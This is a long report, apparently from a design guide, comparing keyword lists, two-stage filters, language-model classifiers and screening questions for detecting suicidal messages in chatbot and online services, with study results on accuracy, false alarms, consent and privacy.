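Phrase lists are the oldest kind of trigger for detecting suicidal messages, and researchers have documented their failures well. In *Online suicide prevention through optimised text classification*, Desmet and Hoste (2017) studied Dutch-language posts on Netlog, a social network popular with teenagers. They explain that a short list of explicit phrases misses someone who writes "Wouldn't it be better if I went now?", while a broader list also flags "political suicide". Phrase lists can also miss misspelled words.

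The Flemish suicide prevention centre supplied 1,040 posts that either matched a search for "suicide" and its Dutch equivalents or had been flagged as suicide-related. Crisis workers read them all and judged that 82% were about suicide in the strict sense. But only 257 posts, about a quarter, contained signs that the writer or somebody the writer knew had suicidal thoughts or plans. A match or flag was therefore good evidence that a post was about suicide, but much weaker evidence that anybody was suicidal.

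Desmet and Hoste trained a classifier and tested it on about 10,000 new posts, 58 of which were about suicide. The better version was correct on 97% of the posts it flagged but found only 62% of the relevant ones. The misses they examined included posts with no explicit mention of suicide. A classifier of that generation thus removed most of the false alarms but still missed indirect language. The study did not measure how many posts a keyword search would miss.

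#### Samaritans Radar

Samaritans, a British charity best known for its telephone helpline, launched Samaritans Radar on 29 October 2014. Anyone could sign up to receive an email when a tweet from someone they followed contained a phrase on the tool's list. The charity wanted to give friends a second chance to see a worrying tweet. Within days, according to Digiday, 3,000 people had signed up and Radar was monitoring more than 1.6 million Twitter accounts, on average over 500 per subscriber.

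Twitter users mocked Radar's false alarms. One joked that he was making a jazz mixtape and might "end it all" with a particular saxophonist. The more serious complaints were about consent and who received the alerts. Samaritans had not told the people it monitored or asked their permission. A petition quoted in BBC's *Samaritans pulls 'suicide watch' Radar app* warned that stalkers and bullies could use the alerts to increase their abuse when their targets were especially low. Others feared that people would stop writing honestly about how they felt. Samaritans suspended Radar after nine days, apologised a week later, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

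Better matching would have stopped jokes from triggering alerts, but it would not have met the petition's objection, because a more accurate alert would have been more useful to a bully as well as to a friend. Radar used public tweets and a simple rule, and it gave nobody a risk score, yet people still found it intolerable because of who received the alerts.

#### GoGuardian

GoGuardian sells software that many US schools use to monitor pupils' browsing. One feature compares the text of every page a pupil visits with a list of terms and flags any matches. To write *GoGuardian*, a study for the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), Maass, Barnett and Kelley obtained records of these flags from ten school districts through public records requests.

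In a California district with about 4,400 pupils, the software flagged 9,387 visits in six days. More than a thousand were searches for video games that the school's filter didn't block, and 44 were visits to the website of the US Holocaust museum. Maass and colleagues found no direct reference to suicide apart from a song title. Elsewhere, the word "cocaine" triggered a flag on the Texas driver's handbook, and the surname "Cox" triggered other flags. The software also flagged a page showing the US Constitution because the page's hidden code contained book titles with the words "bloody" and "Nazi", which the pupil could not see.

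The company told two US senators that this product generated 44 million alerts in 2020, about 4.6 per pupil, and that roughly a tenth of them concerned self-harm. In its support guide, the company warns of "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise".

EFF campaigns against school surveillance, and its study relies on examples chosen to support that position. The study gives no overall rate of false alarms and couldn't show how many pupils in danger the software missed. Most of the terms concerned sex, drugs or games rather than suicide. Maass and colleagues acknowledge that GoGuardian's separate machine-learning product for self-harm did better, and they suggest the language of suicide is more specific. The flags still show what happens when a company applies a long list of terms to everything on a page, including text the pupil cannot see.

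### Building a phrase list

Suppose the invented service wants a list of phrases that trigger a helpline card. It starts with one phrase, "want to die", and tests it on seven messages.

| Message | Does the phrase match? | Should the card appear? |
|---|---|---|
| I want to die | Yes | Yes |
| I wnat to die | No | Yes |
| I want to die my hair blue | Yes | No |
| I don't want to die, I just need a rest | Yes | Probably |
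| My essay asks why Juliet would want to die | Yes | No |
| The bus left without me, I want to die | Yes | Probably not |
| Wouldn't it be better if I went now? | No | Yes |

The first step is to find more phrases, preferably ones used by people who resemble the users. Bloom and colleagues combined several published lists, including ones for a crisis text line and a telehealth service, then revised the combined list using 12,000 entries typed by adolescents on their phones, along with posts from two Reddit forums. The revised list did better on new entries than the two earlier lists they tested it against. Lists can also lack obvious words, so it is worth checking for them. In *Large language models can disambiguate opioid slang on social media*, Carpenter, Samori and colleagues (2026) found that the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug terms contained neither "fentanyl" nor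 "opioid".

The next step is to handle spelling variants. The program can reduce each verb to its base form, so that "want", "wants" and "wanted" count as one word, and it can allow for common typing errors. Short abbreviations must match only whole words. A telehealth company's filter missed a crisis message that mentioned "ER" (emergency room), but adding "ER" without that restriction would also match "never" and "her". Ambiguous words should count only in combination with others. Bloom and colleagues replaced some common verbs with the same verb followed by "myself", which stopped the list from matching everyday uses.

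Negation is hard to handle with a fixed rule. A rule that ignores any match with "not" among the four words before it would discard "I do not know why I want to die". Some of the clearest statements also contain a negative, such as "I don't want to be alive". Even a real denial can matter, because people often say they are safe when somebody has reason to ask. If the response is as mild as a helpline card, the service should probably let negated phrases trigger it.

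The service can avoid some false matches on quoted text by applying the keyword list only to what the user typed, and not to uploaded documents, web pages or the chatbot's own replies. That would have prevented the flag on the US Constitution. Quotation marks help a little in identifying quoted text, but few people use them for song lyrics. Messages about somebody else need different treatment, because a user who is worried about a friend may want the helpline too.

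A keyword list needs exclusions for idioms and misspellings, such as "suicide" in "political suicide" or "want to die" in "want to die my hair". Each exclusion can hide a real case, so the designer should count how many messages it suppresses and read a sample of them. Exclusions won't remove most jokes, since people keep inventing new ones. An estimated 20% of the suicide-related entries in Bloom's larger sample were jokes or exaggerations such as "missed the bus kms", where "kms" means "kill myself".

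Matching a phrase against a list doesn't show whether the user is writing fiction. The service could check whether the user asked for a story earlier in the conversation, but people also write about their own despair in poems and stories. It would be safer to show the card anyway, worded so that it doesn't offend a novelist.

Translating an English keyword list into other languages works poorly. GoGuardian's terms included the Spanish words "pico" and "huevos", which can be slang, so the software flagged restaurant menus offering pico de gallo and huevos rancheros. Each language needs its own list, written by people who speak it and applied only to messages in that language. Dialects need separate testing. Bloom and colleagues report that their list flagged some groups more often, including girls and White adolescents, and that they could not tell whether those groups wrote about suicide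 more or the list fitted their language better.

#### Testing and retiring phrases

The designer has to test the keyword list on ordinary traffic. Among high-risk adolescents, where 0.44% of entries were about suicide, Bloom's list had a positive predictive value (PPV) of 57%, meaning that 57% of the entries it flagged were about suicide. In a younger group, where only 0.06% of entries were about suicide, the list's overall score, which combines PPV and sensitivity, fell from 0.68 to 0.40.

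A random sample of messages is good for measuring false alarms but not misses. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages show signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, so a random sample of 10,000 would contain about five. The designer therefore also needs a set of genuine statements of suicidal thoughts or intent, collected with consent, to measure sensitivity.

The test should give results for each phrase as well as for the whole list. In the California district, the word "unblocked" triggered more than a quarter of a week's flags, and nearly all of those were about games. Counting flags by phrase would have quickly revealed this.

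Finally, phrases go out of date. Slang changes, and Bloom and colleagues note that young people alter their wording when they know that software is monitoring them. The company should record when and why each phrase was added, along with its right and wrong alerts, so that it can remove phrases that are no longer useful. Removing one word may achieve little if others match the same pages. After a review in late 2022, GoGuardian dropped "lesbian" and other LGBTQ terms, but it kept flagging an "Am I gay?" quiz because the page contained the word "sex".

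### A word list in front of a classifier

A list that produces too many false alarms can still be useful as the first of two stages. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes such a system, which the US telehealth company Cerebral built for messages patients send to their care teams. A filter of 275 words and phrases, such as "feel terrible" and "hopelessness", picked out possible crises. A simple statistical model then scored those messages by the words and short phrases in them, and a crisis specialist read the messages it passed on. Besides suicidal thoughts, the system looked for self-injury, domestic violence and thoughts of killing others. Ambiguous messages such as "I need help" counted as crises.

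In October 2022, patients sent 102,471 messages, of which about 0.5% were crises. The results for each stage were as follows.

| Stage | Sensitivity | Specificity | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word filter, on all messages | 99.3% | 91.0% | 5.7% |
| Statistical model, on messages the filter passed | 97.0% | 97.0% | 66% |

The filter passed 9,795 messages. At these rates, the second stage cut them to roughly 800, about two thirds of which were real crises.

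The filter's sensitivity is less certain than the table suggests. The failure analysis counts four crisis messages that the filter missed, including one that contained "tired of being alive". A table in the same paper counts 28, which would lower the sensitivity to about 95%. Cerebral learned of missed messages only when staff noticed them during normal work, and it assumed that every other message the filter screened out was harmless. Both the filter and the staff may have missed some crises.

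Response times fell from an average of over nine hours to daily medians of 8 to 13 minutes. A few very long waits can raise an average without affecting a median, and there was no comparison group, so the true improvement may be smaller, though it was probably still large. Most of the remaining delay arose because the software checked for new messages only every ten minutes. Specialists usually dealt with an alert within a minute. Swaminathan and colleagues did not measure whether patients came to less harm.

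The system's measured specificity also depended heavily on the choice of test messages. It was only 12% in an earlier test, compared with 97% in the later one. Cerebral had filled the earlier test with messages that patients sent in the week before a crisis, and many of those were gloomy without being crises. Ordinary messages about appointments were far easier to distinguish from crisis messages.

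Unlike a general chatbot, Cerebral already had a crisis team and patients who had signed up for care. If the invented service's users send 50 million messages a week and the same filter wrongly matches 9% of the harmless ones, about 4.5 million harmless messages go to the second stage. The filter could still save money, since the service would not have to run a slower model on the other 45 million.

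### Word lists against language models

Recent comparisons of word lists and language models have given conflicting results. Bloom and colleagues tested their list and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 171,468 entries from the phones of 22 high-risk adolescents. Both found 86% of the suicide-related entries. However, 57% of the list's alerts were correct, compared with 36% of the model's, because the model more often flagged general talk of death as talk of suicide.

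The model was more useful as a second stage, reading only the entries the list had flagged and keeping those that seemed sincere, current and about the writer. These entries separated adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour from the others more clearly than the list alone did. The model was still wrong on two thirds of the entries it kept.

Carpenter and colleagues found the opposite for opioids. They compared six existing word lists with four larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on tweets from users in New York and California. The models detected between 69% and 97% of the opioid-related tweets in a labelled sample, while the lists detected between 5% and 39%. Four of the lists had a higher PPV than any of the models, and most of the tweets they flagged were about opioids.

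Ambiguous words caused the opposite problem, false positives. Only 28 of 5,895 tweets containing "smack" were about opioids, so flagging every tweet with that word would be wrong more than 99% of the time. GPT-5 identified 25 of the 28, and 83% of the tweets it flagged were about opioids.

To test what happens when slang changes, they took 160 tweets, half of them about opioids, and replaced each slang word with the name of a Pokémon character. The Drug Enforcement Administration's list matched nearly all the opioid tweets before the change and a tenth of them afterwards. The models used the surrounding words to find 59% of the opioid tweets on average, and 98% of their alerts were right.

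Most of the disagreement probably comes from which models the lists were compared with. Bloom's list had been revised repeatedly on the same kind of text, and it was compared with a small model given eight examples in its prompt. Carpenter's lists came from elsewhere and were compared with much stronger models. Today's models are stronger still, so Bloom's result is a reason to build a list carefully, but it doesn't suggest that lists will outperform current models.

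### When a fixed rule is enough

The best argument for fixed rules is that people can inspect and dispute them. If a helpline card appears because a message contained "want to die", the service can tell the user so, and the user can reply that she misspelled "want to dye my hair". A keyword list behaves the same way until someone edits it, and each edit leaves a record. It also takes very little computing power and can run on the user's phone, so the company learns nothing from messages that don't match.

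Some of these advantages depend on how the company runs the system. GoGuardian's list could in principle be inspected, but outsiders learned its contents through public records requests. A rule creates no profile of the user if it keeps no record of its matches, but counting matches over several months comes close to producing a risk score.

Bloom's list wrongly flagged about 0.3% of harmless entries. If it performed equally well on the invented service's 50 million weekly messages, and 0.05% of those showed signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, it would produce about 21,500 right alerts and 142,000 wrong ones. The PPV would be 13%, well above the 1% threshold for showing a helpline card. But reading all the alerts at five minutes each would take more than 13,000 hours a week, so the service could not send them straight to reviewers, let alone to a relative or the police.

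The hypothetical service can therefore use its phrase list to decide when to show the card and which messages to send for a closer automatic check, while applying its output rule to every reply. The list will still miss the user who asks whether it would be better if she went now. Adding her sentence to the list would not help it catch users who express the same thought in different words.

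## Using a language model to classify what was said

A language model can recognise "Wouldn't it be better if I went now?" as possible talk of suicide even if nobody has put the phrase on a list. It could also estimate how suicidal the user is, but a designer may have to avoid that inference. The designer can instead give the model written categories of statement and ask only which of them a message contains. Laws differ on whether such a label counts as an inference about the user, but anyone who has the message can check the label against it, which they couldn't do with a risk score.

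### Writing labels that describe words

The Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale (C-SSRS), a set of questions that clinicians and crisis lines use, is a good source for the categories. Its five items on suicidal thoughts range from a wish to be dead to a specific plan with intent. In *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026), operators mark each item as present or absent and use separate codes for questions they didn't ask or the caller didn't answer.

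Those extra codes matter for a chatbot because a monitor that only reads messages doesn't ask the user questions. A user may have a plan without mentioning it, so when a message mentions no plan, the monitor should record "not stated" instead of "no plan".

The definitions also have to describe the message, not its writer. Krishnan and colleagues used a scale whose second level includes hopelessness and emotional exhaustion, and they describe their labels as "a proxy for the intensity of response" a post warrants. That suits a psychiatrist deciding what to do next. A clinician might write "is suicidal" or "is hopeless", but a monitor limited to expressed content needs "states a wish to be dead" or "writes that nothing will improve". The invented service could use these labels.

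| C-SSRS item | Label for the message | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wish to be dead | States a wish to be dead or not to wake up | "I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" |
| Non-specific active suicidal thoughts | States thoughts of killing oneself | "I keep thinking about killing myself" |
| Active thoughts with any method | Mentions having considered a method | "I've thought about how I would do it" |
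| Active thoughts with some intent | States an intention to act | "I think I'm really going to do it" |
| Specific plan and intent | States an intention and gives details of a plan | "I'm going to kill myself on Friday" |
| No matching item | Refers to death or suicide without any of the above | "I wonder about death lately" |

For each labelled message, the model also records whose thought it is (the user's, another person's, a character's or unclear), when it applies (now, in the past or unclear) and how the user means it (literally, as a joke, as a denial or unclear). It records "The bus left without me, I want to die" as the user's current wish to be dead, meant as a joke, and the essay about Juliet as a character's wish to be dead. The company can choose a response for each combination and change it later without relabelling anything.

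Self-harm needs its own label. *VEILED-SH* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2026) keeps self-injury separate from suicidal statements because the first is not automatically evidence of the second. For violence, the label could be "states an intention to hurt another person", with fields for whether the message names a target or a time.

VEILED-SH is a collection of 10,003 test prompts that express distress indirectly, drawn mostly from Singaporean sources. Ten people with mental-health training and experience reviewed its labels over three rounds, and their discussions pointed to the need to label what a message supports without inferring a clinical state that the writer hasn't expressed. But one group of labels covers the writer's motive, such as getting relief from a feeling or making others notice. A motive is an internal state, so a designer who may not infer such states should leave that group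 out, even though Tan and colleagues allow "unknown" as an answer.

The prompt should include examples of each label. When Bloom and colleagues tried prompts without examples, GPT-4o mini didn't reliably separate talk of depression or anxiety from talk of suicide. Having the model quote the words that support its label also helps. A simple program can then confirm that those words appear in the message, and a reviewer can immediately see the basis for the label.

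### What the model still infers

The model has to interpret a message to apply even the most carefully defined label. It labels a remark about wanting to die after missing a bus as a joke because people rarely want to die for that reason. It attributes a line to a character because the user asked for a story ten messages earlier. It can label "Wouldn't it be better if I went now?" as talk of suicide only by assuming that "went" means "died".

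These are inferences about what the user means, and they come close to inferences about what she feels. If she wasn't joking about the bus, she may be in danger. A workable limit is to let the model use the conversation and general knowledge of how people talk, but not a view of what this user is like. For example, it shouldn't classify the bus remark as sincere on the grounds that she has seemed low all week. With this limit, the model would probably take the remark less seriously than a friend who knew about her week.

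When a message supports two readings, the label should be "unclear". Without that option, the model has to pick one, and its label will look as certain in the record as the label for an obvious case.

People don't always agree on how to read a message either. In Krishnan's study, three psychiatrists graded the same 20 posts from written definitions, without a training session. Each pair disagreed on only two or three posts, and never by more than one level. Tan and colleagues had three clinicians and three peer supporters label 30 prompts for meaning, motive and the best response. On average, two clinicians shared about 55% of the labels that either had chosen, and two peer supporters shared about 51%. Tan's task was much broader, so the studies don't conflict. Together they are a reason to keep the label set narrow and exclude the choice of response.

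### Accuracy on simulated and real messages

Some of the highest published accuracy figures are for a filter from the health technology company Verily. The filter first decides whether a message contains a crisis and then names the kind. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, tested it on 1,800 messages written by language models. Half contained crises, including suicide, self-harm, abuse and violence towards others. The first stage caught 99.0% of the crises and correctly left 99.2% of the other messages unflagged.

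For suicide, the paper reports a sensitivity of 96.7%, a specificity of 97.8% and a positive predictive value (PPV) of 87.5%. These figures are for the second stage only, which classified the 898 messages that the first stage had flagged. About 14% of those messages concerned suicide. Across all 1,800 messages, the sensitivity was 94.4% and the specificity 99.0%. At OpenAI's estimated base rate of 0.05% of messages, the PPV would be about 4.5% using the figures for all 1,800 messages, or about 2% using those for the second stage.

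The real PPV could be higher, because at least ten of the 17 messages that the filter wrongly labelled as suicide were about some other crisis, and such messages would be rare on a general chatbot. The filter flagged only seven of the 900 ordinary messages as a crisis of any kind, so at most seven of the 17 were ordinary messages.

There are stronger reasons to expect a lower PPV. The ordinary messages in the first dataset were health enquiries about topics such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a crisis, and 91% of the crisis messages were explicit. On 794 messages from an NVIDIA dataset, the filter's specificity for any crisis fell to 85.9%. Nelson and colleagues calculate that if 0.5% of messages were crises, the PPV would be 38% with the error rates from the first dataset and 3% with those from the second. Most of them work for Verily, but they don't oversell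 the filter and they recommend that people check its alerts.

The filter did best on violence, where it caught 99.2% of the messages. OpenAI's general moderation model caught 91.6% of the violent messages but only 67.5% of the messages about suicide. The threats in the test may have been more explicit than the messages about suicide.

Real conversations were harder to grade. The 2025 study *An Explainable Artificial Intelligence Text Classifier for Suicidality Prediction*, by Thomas, Lucht and colleagues, used 1,348 chat sessions from krisenchat, a German crisis line for young people. Three trained raters sorted the sessions by C-SSRS level into not suicidal, suicidal thoughts (the two lowest items) and advanced engagement (a method, an intent or an attempt). The study compared a classifier built on a pretrained language model with an older kind that represents each word without its context.

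| Category | Language model: sensitivity | Language model: PPV | Word-based model: sensitivity | Word-based model: PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not suicidal | 100% | 97% | 86% | 61% |
| Suicidal thoughts | 65% | 71% | 69% | 59% |
| Advanced engagement | 72% | 69% | 28% | 67% |

The language model rarely confused a suicidal session with a non-suicidal one, but it often mixed up the two suicidal categories. Using it to decide whether to show a helpline would therefore be safer than using it to decide who needs urgent attention.

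The separation between suicidal and non-suicidal sessions was probably cleaner in this test than it would be in use. Thomas and colleagues took the suicidal sessions from those that counsellors had already marked, and replaced any comparison session in which they found suicidal thoughts. The test therefore left out many of the hidden cases that a monitor most needs to find. They also repeated sessions from the rarer categories until all three categories were the same size, so the PPVs wouldn't carry over to a real service.

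### Agreement between models and clinicians

Another way to test a label is to check whether different models give the same one. In *aipsy-judge*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) had GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash judge 3,000 chatbot messages from scripted conversations. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.80 for whether a crisis was present, and all three models agreed 93% of the time.

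The models agreed almost as closely on how well the chatbot had handled the crisis (alpha 0.77) as on whether a crisis was present. But they differed widely over what counted as a failure. Claude rated 31% of the replies to a crisis as failures, and Gemini only 10%. Gemini gave full marks to one reply that was warm but offered no crisis resources, even though the user had the means of self-harm at hand. Agreement on empathy was far lower, with an alpha of 0.24. These results are somewhat reassuring for a monitor's designer, because the monitor has to judge whether a crisis is present, which is the easier question.

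Models can agree and still be wrong, so a psychologist also judged 173 of the exchanges and found a crisis in 12. Each model missed two or three of those and flagged between five and 15 others, a false-positive rate of 3% to 9%. Keeman and Keeman consider false alarms the safer error, since a reviewer only has to take a second look. That is reasonable for a clinic, but the invented service handles 50 million messages a week, so even a 3% rate would mean 1.5 million extra reviews a week. Ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms than these conversations, which Keeman and Keeman wrote to escalate. The figures are only a rough guide because they rest on one psychologist's judgment and 12 cases.

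*AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar exercise with more clinicians. It validates VERA-MH, an automated test in which one model plays a user, a chatbot answers, and another model judges the chatbot's safety. Three clinicians independently rated each of 90 conversations. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, and GPT-4o's alpha with their consensus was 0.81. The judge found 77% to 85% of the behaviour the clinicians considered potentially harmful, depending on which model was used.

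The VERA-MH results show that a model with detailed written criteria can agree with clinicians about as well as clinicians agree with each other. Agreement was weaker when the simulated user disclosed less. VERA-MH evaluates what the chatbot did, so the results don't show how well a model labels a user's message.

The study also offers a rare check on inferring a state from text, because each simulated user had a scripted level of suicide risk. After reading a whole conversation, the clinicians chose the scripted level 72% of the time, and nearly all their errors underestimated the risk. Some of these errors may have occurred because the models playing the users didn't always follow the script. Still, experienced clinicians often missed the scripted level even with a full transcript, which is a good reason to have a model classify what was said instead of inferring the user's state.

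### Compared with a keyword list

| Criterion | Keyword list | Language model with written labels |
|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | Misses any wording that nobody has listed | Catches much unlisted wording, but still has trouble with hints |
| False alarms | Jokes, lyrics and words with two meanings | Fewer from double meanings, more from general talk of death or sadness |
| Explainability | The matched phrase is the whole explanation | Can quote the words, but its stated reason may not match its decision |
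| Stability | Changes only when somebody edits the list | Can change with a new model, a new prompt or a compressed version |

It is hard to tell whether Bloom's list or Verily's suicide label produces fewer false alarms overall, because they were tested on different kinds of text. The list wrongly flagged about 0.3% of harmless entries in teenagers' real typing, and the label wrongly flagged about 1% of simulated messages that weren't about suicide.

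A model's explanations call for some caution. Keeman and Keeman describe a case in which a model identified a safety failure in its written reasoning but didn't reflect it in its score. Thomas and colleagues used a separate program to find which words had influenced their classifier, and the signs of suicidal thoughts included self-references and negations. A user can dispute the claim that she wrote that she wants to die, but she can do little to dispute a label based on how often she wrote "I" and "not". Asking the model to quote the user avoids some of these problems, because the label has to be judged by the quoted words.

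The model's clearest disadvantage is instability. When Bentley and colleagues ran the same model five times on the same conversations, the alpha between runs was 0.92 to 0.98. The alpha between two different models was only 0.73 to 0.87. Replacing the model can therefore change many labels even if the prompt stays the same.

A newer or larger model isn't necessarily better at the task. Krishnan and colleagues scored models from 0 to 1 on how well they reproduced a psychiatrist's four-level ratings. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, scored 0.56, while the larger and more recent Claude Fable 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. The differences are small for a set of 516 posts, but they are no reason to expect an upgrade to help.

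An update can also break a monitor. Keeman and Keeman trained a small model that runs on the user's own equipment, and their first version nearly always left out the crisis field, which came last in its output. Agreement with the reference labels fell from 0.65 to 0.03, on a scale where 0 is chance. Moving the field solved the problem. A company should therefore keep the model version fixed and run a standard set of labelled messages through the monitor before every change.

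Claude Haiku 4.5 cost $1.05 per thousand posts in Krishnan's test. At that price, labelling all 50 million of the invented service's weekly messages would cost about $52,500 a week, or five cents a user. Labelling only the roughly 163,500 messages that the phrase list flags would cost about $170 a week. This would remove false alarms but wouldn't recover anything the list missed. The service would have to run the model on every message to find the user who asks whether it would be better if she went now.

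### Passive and indirect statements

Hanson describes a "critical gap" in language models' ability to recognise passive suicidal ideation. Hanson's example, the sentence about wondering about death, comes from a small pilot, *Evaluating a Consumer LLM for Suicide Risk Response Calibration* (Keskin, Park and Bozkurt, 2026). Keskin, Park and Bozkurt gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 60 short clinical vignettes, 20 of which expressed suicidal thoughts without a plan. The model's reply to that sentence is the only failure they report.

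In a longer account, Keskin notes that the model did respond to "Sometimes I wish I could go to sleep and not wake up" by expressing concern and giving a crisis number. That sentence also expresses passive ideation, but its meaning is plain, so the pilot suggests that the difficulty lies more in indirect wording than in passive ideation itself. One miss by one model can't establish a general gap, and Keskin and colleagues did not measure whether independent coders would have scored the replies the same way. They also tested how the chatbot replied rather than how it classified messages, and a model that answers a remark about death philosophically might still have labelled it correctly if prompted to do so.

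The review *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* finds that in simulations, chatbots often miss indirect language and signs spread over several messages. It also finds almost no research on detection in consumer chatbots. In Krishnan's study, every moderation tool and prompted model scored lowest on the level that contains passive ideation, with scores between 0.15 and 0.32.

A low score there doesn't always mean the model missed the danger. One version of OpenAI's moderation tool put 21 of the 54 posts at that level into the highest category, which covers attempts and immediate danger. All the posts came from a suicide forum, so the test couldn't show whether a model would detect such a post among ordinary messages. The prompted models did much better on a second set, made up of 405 single sentences written by clinicians, which are closer in length to chat messages.

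In the most recent test, from October 2026, Tan and colleagues gave 2,001 of their indirect prompts to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. Three other models judged the replies against policies based on the six practitioners. The five models gave emotional support in 90% to nearly 100% of the cases where a policy called for it, but asked a clarifying question in only 60% to 83% of the cases where a policy called for one. Under the strictest clinician's policy, between 11% and 13% of the replies failed altogether.

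Models of late 2026 thus usually detect that something is wrong, but often don't find out what. The test doesn't show whether they would label a hint correctly, because it scored replies rather than labels and used automated copies of the practitioners to set the standard. It also left out the safeguards added to finished products. The claim that language models miss passive ideation is out of date for plain statements, but there is still little evidence about hints.

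Better models will help only to a point, because some messages don't reveal the user's internal state. *Two-Stage Voting for Robust and Efficient Suicide Risk Detection on Social Media* (2025) cites a finding that 78% of patients who died by suicide had denied suicidal thoughts in their final conversations, and even a model that classified those statements correctly would label them as denials.

The accurate label for the sentence about wondering about death is "refers to death or suicide", with the intended meaning unclear. A monitor that labels such sentences "wish to be dead" will also flag philosophy students reading Epicurus, but a monitor that ignores them will miss some people in danger. The practitioners who reviewed Tan's labels stressed asking a follow-up question when a single message leaves the situation uncertain, and warned that neither a refusal nor a referral is right for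 everyone.

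## Asking the user and arranging consent in advance

When a message leaves a user's state unclear, the service can ask her about it. It can also agree with her beforehand on what to do if she writes that she is in danger. Both methods suit a designer who is not allowed to infer internal states, because the user either describes her own state or chooses the response. They work only if users are willing to be honest with the service.

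### Short screening questions

Hospitals and clinics already use short suicide questionnaires that a chatbot could borrow from. The C-SSRS, whose levels supplied the text labels in the previous section, has a screener version of up to seven items. According to *Suicide Screening Tools for Pediatric Emergency Department Patients*, a patient who reports thoughts of killing herself gets further questions about method, intent and plan, and every patient gets a question about past behaviour. The Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ) take less than two minutes, according to the US National Institute of Mental Health's *Ask Suicide-Screening Questions Information Sheet*. The PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, covers suicide only in its ninth item.

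| Screener | What it asks about | Period | Usual positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| C-SSRS screener | Wish to be dead; thoughts of killing oneself and, if present, method, intent and plan; suicidal behaviour | Past month, or three months for behaviour | Any recent thoughts or an attempt |
| ASQ | Wish to be dead; feeling that oneself or one's family would be better off; thoughts of killing oneself; past attempts | Past week or few weeks, or lifetime for attempts | Any yes, or a refusal to answer |
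| PHQ-9, item 9 | How often the person has had "thoughts that you would be better off dead or of hurting yourself" | Past two weeks | Any answer above "not at all" |

*Ask Suicide-Screening Questions (ASQ)* (Horowitz, Bridge and colleagues, 2012) reports that the ASQ had a sensitivity of 96.9% and a specificity of 87.6% among young patients in emergency departments, compared with another questionnaire about suicidal thoughts. These figures measure how well two sets of answers agree, not whether the ASQ predicts later attempts or deaths.

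In a hospital, a patient who says she is having thoughts of killing herself right now gets an immediate mental health evaluation, and NIMH tells staff to keep her in sight until then. A chatbot can't do that. *Asynchronous Versus Synchronous Screening for Depression and Suicidality* warns that item 9 is of limited use unless a proper assessment and response follow it. Before a company lets its chatbot ask about suicidal thoughts, it should therefore decide what it will offer someone who answers yes.

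On the invented service, a weak trigger could lead to a question instead of an alert. When a user writes "I wonder about death lately", the chatbot could respond to the remark and then ask whether she has been thinking of killing herself. People often don't mention such thoughts unless asked. In *Assessing the Need for Mental Health Support From Free-Text Responses*, a model that assessed written answers tended to miss suicidality, and it improved when the researchers added an explicit question. Part of the gain came from the study's design, because the therapists who set the standard had rated each person's need for support right after assessing suicidality.

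One question may not be enough to identify suicidal thoughts. *Single-Item Measurement of Suicidal Behaviors* reports a survey of 1,570 people, 332 of whom said they had never seriously thought about killing themselves. When asked follow-up questions, about 14% of those 332 said they had thought that they should, or maybe should, kill themselves, and another 38% reported passive thoughts such as wishing to be dead. A chatbot should therefore ask about both kinds of thought, as the C-SSRS screener and the ASQ do.

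### Whether asking does harm

Research so far gives little support to the common worry that asking about suicide could put the idea into someone's head. *On the Iatrogenic Risk of Assessing Suicidality* (2018) pooled 13 studies and found no significant harm. Polihronis, Cloutier and colleagues reviewed eight studies comparing people who were asked with people who weren't, and found no significant effect on distress, self-injury, or suicidal thoughts and behaviour. They still want more randomised trials before anyone draws a firm conclusion.

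In *The benefits and risks of asking research participants about suicide*, Blades, Stritzke and colleagues (2018) found that, across 18 studies, suicidal thoughts fell slightly after people answered questions about suicide or saw related material. The drop was nearly twice as large in adolescents as in adults. Some of this drop might have happened anyway, since people who feel unusually bad at the first measurement tend to feel better at the next.

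Repeated questions may bother some people. In *Examination of Acceptability, Feasibility, and Iatrogenic Effects of Ecological Momentary Assessment*, participants answered frequent questions about suicidal thoughts in daily life, and some later reported negative effects. The researchers asked about these effects a week or two after the questioning ended and didn't ask whether the questions had ever helped, so the reports probably lean negative.

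The people in these studies had agreed to take part in research or were seeing a clinician. A chatbot would interrupt a conversation about something else to ask, and some users might find that alarming or insulting. The evidence justifies asking after a trigger has fired, but not asking every user every day.

### What an answer predicts

A user who answers yes has told the service about her distress, which is reason enough to offer help, but her answer is a poor predictor of suicide. *Association between suicidal ideation and suicide* (McHugh, Corderoy and colleagues, 2019) pooled 71 studies that recorded whether people had expressed suicidal thoughts and whether they later died by suicide. The studies covered 4.7 million people and 5,811 suicides.

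| Setting | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive predictive value (PPV) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric patients | 46% | 81% | 3.9% |
| Other settings, such as primary care | 22% | 96% | 0.3% |

Outside psychiatry, nearly four in five people who died by suicide had not expressed suicidal thoughts when assessed. Of all the people assessed who had expressed such thoughts, about one in 330 died by suicide, often over a follow-up of several years. Sensitivity, the share of people who died by suicide who had expressed suicidal thoughts, ranged from 0 to 97% in individual studies. Suicidal thoughts can come and go within hours, so many of those who died may have answered truthfully long before their crisis.

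Predictions remain poor even over shorter follow-up periods. In *Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale Screen Version*, Bjureberg, Dahlin and colleagues (2022) followed 18,684 patients from a psychiatric emergency department in Stockholm. Of the 3,776 who had at least thought about a method, seven died by suicide within a week and 37 within a year. Another 70 patients who died by suicide within the year had given milder answers or had no recorded score.

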